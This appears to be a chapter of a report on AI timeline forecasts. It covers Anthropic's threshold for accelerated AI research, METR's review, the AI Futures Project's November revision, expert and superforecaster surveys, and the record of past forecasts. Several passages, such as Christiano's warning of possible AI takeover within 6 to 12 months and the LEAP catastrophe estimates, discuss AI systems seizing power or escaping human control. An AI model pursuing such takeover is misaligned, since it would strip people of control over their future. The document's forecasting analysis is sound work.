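Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. It put average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

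The policy that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions, as Cotra summarises them:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

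METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy and METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected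 to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

The two statements are compatible, since the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen. The data can't settle whether observed progress was already twice as fast, which is still disputed. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate that was sustained. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the speedup would be smaller by the policy's standard.

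Doubling the pace of AI research is not a threshold for runaway progress. A company could permanently double its pace without its progress continuing to accelerate, and a feedback loop strong enough to cause runaway progress would look unremarkable at first.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

The AI Futures Project reacted within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of METR's main estimate:

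1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

They estimated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
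| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, supposing that better software alone can sustain the loop | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation. The AI Futures Model includes it, which is one reason its forecast date is so early. The date moved later when the forecasters also required simulations to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implied slower growth than in most of the matching simulations.

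All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. In August, the earliest forecast in the group came from Kokotajlo's model, which gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For comparison, a simpler model that Kwa published for METR in February predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated in around 2032.

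METR's finding surprised Lifland and colleagues. Even their most aggressive model forecast from August, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They said they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their work might contain errors.

A surprise that large could mean that the model was too slow or that 1.7 is too high. Someone who fully trusted the 4% would need, to reach even odds, evidence 24 times more likely if the speed-up was real than if it wasn't. METR's estimate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up, is hardly that strong by itself. The forecasters had other evidence too, and may reasonably have distrusted their own model. But they kept only the simulations that match 1.7, which treats that number as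 certain, so their date of February 2027 is too confident.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If AI's share of the speed-up is really 40%, several of the dates will be wrong together. The method that uses staff's own reports gives the latest date, even though such reports are probably exaggerated. The forecasters think that trend may be growing faster than exponentially, which would make that date earlier.

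### Scarce chips and research judgement

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson, who built the 2023 model of partial automation, divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report convinced him that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI had led to a large rise in labour. He thinks the third link may be a little stronger too.

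A lack of computing power could weaken the second link. Suppose a project takes eight days of work and two days of computer time. Researchers who work ten times as fast finish it in 2.8 days instead of ten, and even infinitely fast ones still need two. Some economists expect a stricter limit, in which progress can't speed up unless labour and computing power both grow faster. Davidson thinks METR's report rules that out, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power. He still thinks a shortage of chips could slow research later, as computer time becomes a larger share of each project.

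Earlier economic evidence on this link was inconclusive. In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power in research. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of important experiments, labour could hardly replace it at all. Davidson has a related worry that some algorithms may work only at a larger scale, in which case nobody could discover them without bigger training runs.

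*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust too. The finding also covers only the next year, and Davidson says a lasting acceleration "still could go either way".

Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, so eight years of ordinary progress would take about three or four. If he is right, forecasts based on past trends could give dates that are much too late, even if the doublings don't keep getting shorter.

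Research judgement might limit the automation of AI research before chips do. METR's estimate covers tasks where someone can define success in advance, and AI is best at these. Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, but expected AI to have time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The two forecasts differ because parts of research are hard to check: choosing a question, noticing that a result is suspicious, and giving up on an idea at the right time. An AI that could only run experiments would make researchers much faster without replacing them, and SAR requires AI to choose the experiments as well.

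The investigation also covered only one company, during the period when it caught up with the leader. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because a company that is behind already knows that certain things are possible. This was a better explanation for its faster progress in late 2025 than it is now that Anthropic's models are in the lead. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster in early 2026, but that may only reflect a backlog of unused improvements. A similar investigation at OpenAI would be especially informative, because its gain from the switch to reasoning models came two years earlier and could not explain a new acceleration in 2026.

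## What experts and forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project's forecasters, a handful of people who study the subject full time, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Larger groups of experts give much later dates, usually for milestones that are harder to reach. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of the earlier polls, in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys have mostly produced dates within ten or fifteen years of these.

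### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The response rate was 15%, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the method, while a similar survey by another team got 4%. Grace's team paid respondents about $50 each, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views about risk.

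*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part in the 2023 survey. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to leave out tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and judge feasibility, whether or not anyone adopted the technology. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for a war or a ban.

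Others answered a question about the "full automation of labour", the point at which unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

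To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gave, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement, and other reasonable choices would give different years.

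The form of the question affects the answers even more. Half of the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. Those who named years put an even chance at 2040, 17 years after the survey, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years after. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

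Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon". Her team collected the 2023 answers seven months after GPT-4 came out and before any company had released a reasoning model, so those answers are better evidence of researchers' views then than now.

### Every task or every job

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is hard to defend. A job consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job. If HLMI arrives in 2047, full automation should be feasible then or very soon after. Yet the two dates have been more than 60 years apart in each of the three surveys, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

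They mention two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

The sequence of jobs seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures typical office work. A risk of disruption would have to be enormous to add 69 years. But nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't show which date is better. Thinking about hard cases might correct a careless answer, or it might lead people to give one vivid example too much weight.

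Another survey question gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation.

Both milestones require much more than the capability premise does. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, including physical ones. So a researcher could answer 2116 and still expect APS systems by 2035.

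The respondents were also less sure than the AI Futures Project that progress would speed up sharply after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would be thirty years after.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters earned that title through their records in earlier tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics.

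The panel gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
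2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a person. It is also easier than the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, which has to beat the top experts. Even so, the median expert's date was 2050, three years later than AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The easier milestone should come first, so the two groups must hold different views, or the form of the questions must have had a large effect on the answers.

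The 2050 figure also leaves something out, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. For a forecaster who holds both of these views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Supposing that AGI arrives this century, the published figures for a typical expert are a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s and 75% by 2065. This range describes how uncertain a typical expert is, and experts may disagree with each other by more or less than that.

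Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. The gap is tiny beside a range of 26 years, but its direction is unexpected. In an earlier wave of the survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress.

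The superforecasters also gave an earlier date for a nearer milestone. Panellists forecast when an AI would have a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success, on METR's software tasks. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the number of doublings still needed was:

log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4

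If those doublings finish some time in 2030, each one takes 18 to 23 months. METR's original estimate was seven months, and its estimates for recent models were shorter. The median expert was therefore forecasting a severe slowdown, perhaps without realising it. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An expert who expected software skills to improve so slowly would naturally put AGI decades away, which is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight.

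The panel's answers about AI's effect on society are harder to reconcile with its AGI dates. Experts assigned probabilities for 2040 to levels on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average they gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, but the median AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The figures may differ because one is an average and the other is based on medians, or because AI might change the world as much as farming did without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. Still, quoting only the AGI date makes these experts sound more sceptical than they are.

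### Asking a panel what the panel will think

LEAP asked its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year in which they expected this to happen.

The institute asks in this way because people will probably argue about whether a particular system is AGI, and no instrument can measure it. A panel vote settles the question, so the institute can reward forecasters for being right.

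The drawback is that each forecaster has to predict experts' judgments as well as technology. An expert who expects a system to meet the definition in 2035, but thinks most of her colleagues won't admit it until 2040, should answer 2040. Nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2070, or whether there will be one. Panellists may well have ignored all this and answered the simpler question of when a system will meet the definition, but the published figures can't show how many did.

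*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, misreported the answers to a similar question in LEAP's first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for actual progress. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", but the announcement presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

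Readers objected, and titotal, the physicist who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, wrote a full analysis of the error. A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. If pollsters expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote, her chance of winning the election might be 90%. Similarly, someone who was almost certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The experts' probabilities therefore can't be worked out from the shares they predicted.

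The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. For the wave 8 question, the institute avoided the error by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

### How capability affects the panel's view of the danger

In wave 9, a few weeks later, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two of the scenarios:

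| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts therefore agree with Carlsmith that the danger depends heavily on capability, though they don't think very capable AI would make a catastrophe likely. Their catastrophe also differs from his, since ten per cent of people could die without humanity losing its future.

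The experts also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might do little to slow research, since a company can keep using a model it isn't allowed to release. But the forecast suggests that the usual assumption that governments won't interfere is doubtful.

### Metaculus

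Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2038 when Carlsmith checked in 2021. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

The platform's main AGI question requires a single system to pass four tests. It must convince judges that it is human during a two-hour test in which they are trying to tell it from a person. It must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average. And it must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

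An AI model from late 2026 would find the exam and the programming problems easy. Assembling the model car is probably the hardest test, because it requires a robot with good hands. Even a system that could run a company or break into any network would not count as AGI on Metaculus until someone connected it to such a robot. The 2031 median is thus partly a forecast about robotics, and robotics matters much less for the capability premise. The median also dates from 2025, so it reflects none of the evidence from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

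### What the heads of AI companies have said

AI company leaders seldom give a median forecast. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI emerging over the next five to ten years. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company might completely fail to reach it.

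Only Hassabis's statement closely resembles an ordinary forecast. "As early as 2026" gives the early end of a range, so someone who thought 2035 most likely could honestly say it. Altman's date was a goal. He presumably wouldn't have announced one he thought absurd, but companies often set goals they will probably miss.

In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The statement says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory went further, commenting that these companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The joint statement gives no date and says that the effect of automation on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

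### Individual forecasts after METR's report

METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace led several well-known commentators to revise their views in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected many of the responses and warned that people were using "timelines" to mean different things: the date when a system with certain abilities exists, when AI changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, or when AI is visibly in charge.

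Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Together these forecasts imply a median in 2028. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

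Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who used to run OpenAI's alignment work, is more alarmed. In September, before METR's report, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he gave three days of talks and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

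Christiano's milestone is takeover, which would require AI systems capable of taking power to try to do so and succeed. His probability that such systems will exist within a year must therefore be at least as high as his probability of takeover within that year. But "possible" could mean 5% or 40%, so his statement can't be turned into a median date.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Earlier in 2026, Patel argued that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. The two views are consistent, and a reader who holds both should be less frightened by the 2030 date than Christiano is.

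Press reports can blur these distinctions. According to the headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz would agree that this is possible, but he thinks a later date is more likely.

The sceptics mostly don't give dates. Gary Marcus denies that AGI has arrived, which is compatible with its arriving in 2028. Yann LeCun denies that training on text alone will ever produce human-level AI, and nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused Anthropic's speed-up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast AI's effects on society, not its abilities. None of them gives a median date, so their views are hard to prove wrong and hard to compare with forecasts such as Patel's median of 2030.

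### The forecasts side by side

| Who | When | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: the same for every job | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI: one system passes four tests, including robotic assembly | 2031 | – |
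| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: most panellists agree it beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR: automated researchers replace the best human ones | 2027 | – |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | About 2028 (implied) | Below 50% in 2027 |
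| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | – |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, since SAR covers one profession and HLMI covers all of them. They also differ because of timing. Everyone in the table with a date before 2031 had seen METR's report, and the surveyed experts had not. But Patel's date for superintelligence is twenty years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though his is the harder cognitive milestone. Six months of news can hardly explain all of that gap. The most likely explanation is that Patel and the AI Futures Project expect AI research to speed itself up, and the typical panellist doesn't.

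### Who answers, and what they know

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists about the technology, because people who think AI has a great future are more likely to make a career of it. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), which did not ask about timing, 51% of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed.

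A response rate of 15% leaves room for further bias. Grace found that people with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Critics have worried more about bias in the questions on extinction, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how they were framed. Grace replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. That is a good answer to concerns about who took part, but it doesn't address the effects of wording, which Grace herself lists among the survey's most serious limits.

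Financial interest is a bigger concern with company leaders. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors pay more for a company that seems close to automating research. Its competitors have the same incentive. That incentive is a good reason to discount a chief executive's optimistic date, but it explains *Pacing the Frontier* less well, since the signatories asked for tools that could slow down their own employers. Critics have interests too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and independent writers on both sides gain readers by being emphatic.

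Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing when others will succeed. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the views of its more than 4,000 survey respondents were valuable for reasons other than predictive power. Most AI researchers work on one narrow problem and have no special knowledge of chip supply, investment or the leading companies' unreleased work.

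Superforecasters have demonstrated skill, but mainly on questions that were settled within months. Nobody has a long record of forecasting technology twenty years ahead, because building one would take several careers. Forecasters also spend different amounts of time on their answers. Grace's survey takes about 15 minutes, and LEAP's panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early waves, while the AI Futures Project has worked on its forecasts for years. More time allows for better arguments, but it can also lead a small group of colleagues to persuade each other of the same mistake.

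Experts in the same field can also disagree widely about the same evidence. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's proof on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out in 2026.

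## How past forecasts fared and how wide the uncertainty is

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts set dates that were far too soon, but recent forecasts of AI scores on particular tests have more often underestimated how fast those scores would rise.

### Early overconfidence

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960, and it was wrong counting from either date. In context the forecast is milder than it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving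 people face to face. But he had also forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty years.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

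Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate how overconfident the field was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained basic mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median estimate of 50 years was longer than in almost every survey since.

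A few prominent optimists made most of the early failed forecasts. Some of them thought that chess required whatever makes people intelligent, so a machine that mastered it would be close to mastering everything else. Forecasters who infer general ability from progress in coding could be making a similar mistake, but they have far better evidence than Simon did because they can test systems that already do a wide range of useful work.

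### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and 15 had already failed. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. They concluded that the expert predictions were indistinguishable from the non-expert ones.

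That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala thought one column showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

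When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The preference for that range remains after the correction, though the data are sparse.

Recent surveys partly fit the pattern. In 2023, AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, and in 2026 the LEAP experts put AGI 24 years away. But if people always answered "about twenty years", their predicted date would get a year later every year, and AI researchers' date has become earlier since 2016, when they put the same milestone 45 years away. The old pattern is a reason to distrust quick answers, but it doesn't show that the true date is later than people say.

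### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

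| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent of one another, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would have been:

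0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000. But the results weren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. The superforecasters made one large mistake that affected all four results, which counts less against them than four separate mistakes would.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because experts expect fast progress in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

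Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the formula either. This is some support for using trends to forecast a few years ahead, though questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events that didn't happen were easy to get right this way.

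Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt recalled in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that an earlier set of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks had been so low that the actual results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. He and the experts he spoke to had also expected slower progress.

Some forecasts, however, were about right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 for 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

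### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for LEAP, did the most recent scoring. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his own forecasts and those of several groups with what had happened by October.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
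| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
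| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. The largest error was in mathematics, where the researchers' median forecast was off by almost thirty years. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

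Todd blames two mistakes for his underestimates of AI progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how quickly low scores would rise. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will forecast 10% after another year and a half. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it will be 32%.

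His selection probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because it leans towards mathematics and coding, where AI has improved fastest. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, according to RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. That might have inflated some scores, but it can't explain how AI solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

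Some forecasts were too fast. Todd expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high, though within the range he gave. Company leaders also tended to predict developments too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Nobody knows how this error would grow over longer periods. If developments forecast within three years could also take up to three times as long, an automated researcher promised for 2028 might not arrive until the mid-2030s.

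Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though test scores rose much faster than expected. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that widespread effects take time, but it isn't evidence against the capability premise, because a system can be dangerous before many businesses use it.

### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive forecasts when Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025. Todd cites the forecasters' own estimate that events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would then take:

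24 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 27 months, or 24 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 34 months

It would therefore happen between summer 2027 and early 2028. A delay of three to ten months is small compared with the decades that separate some of the surveys.

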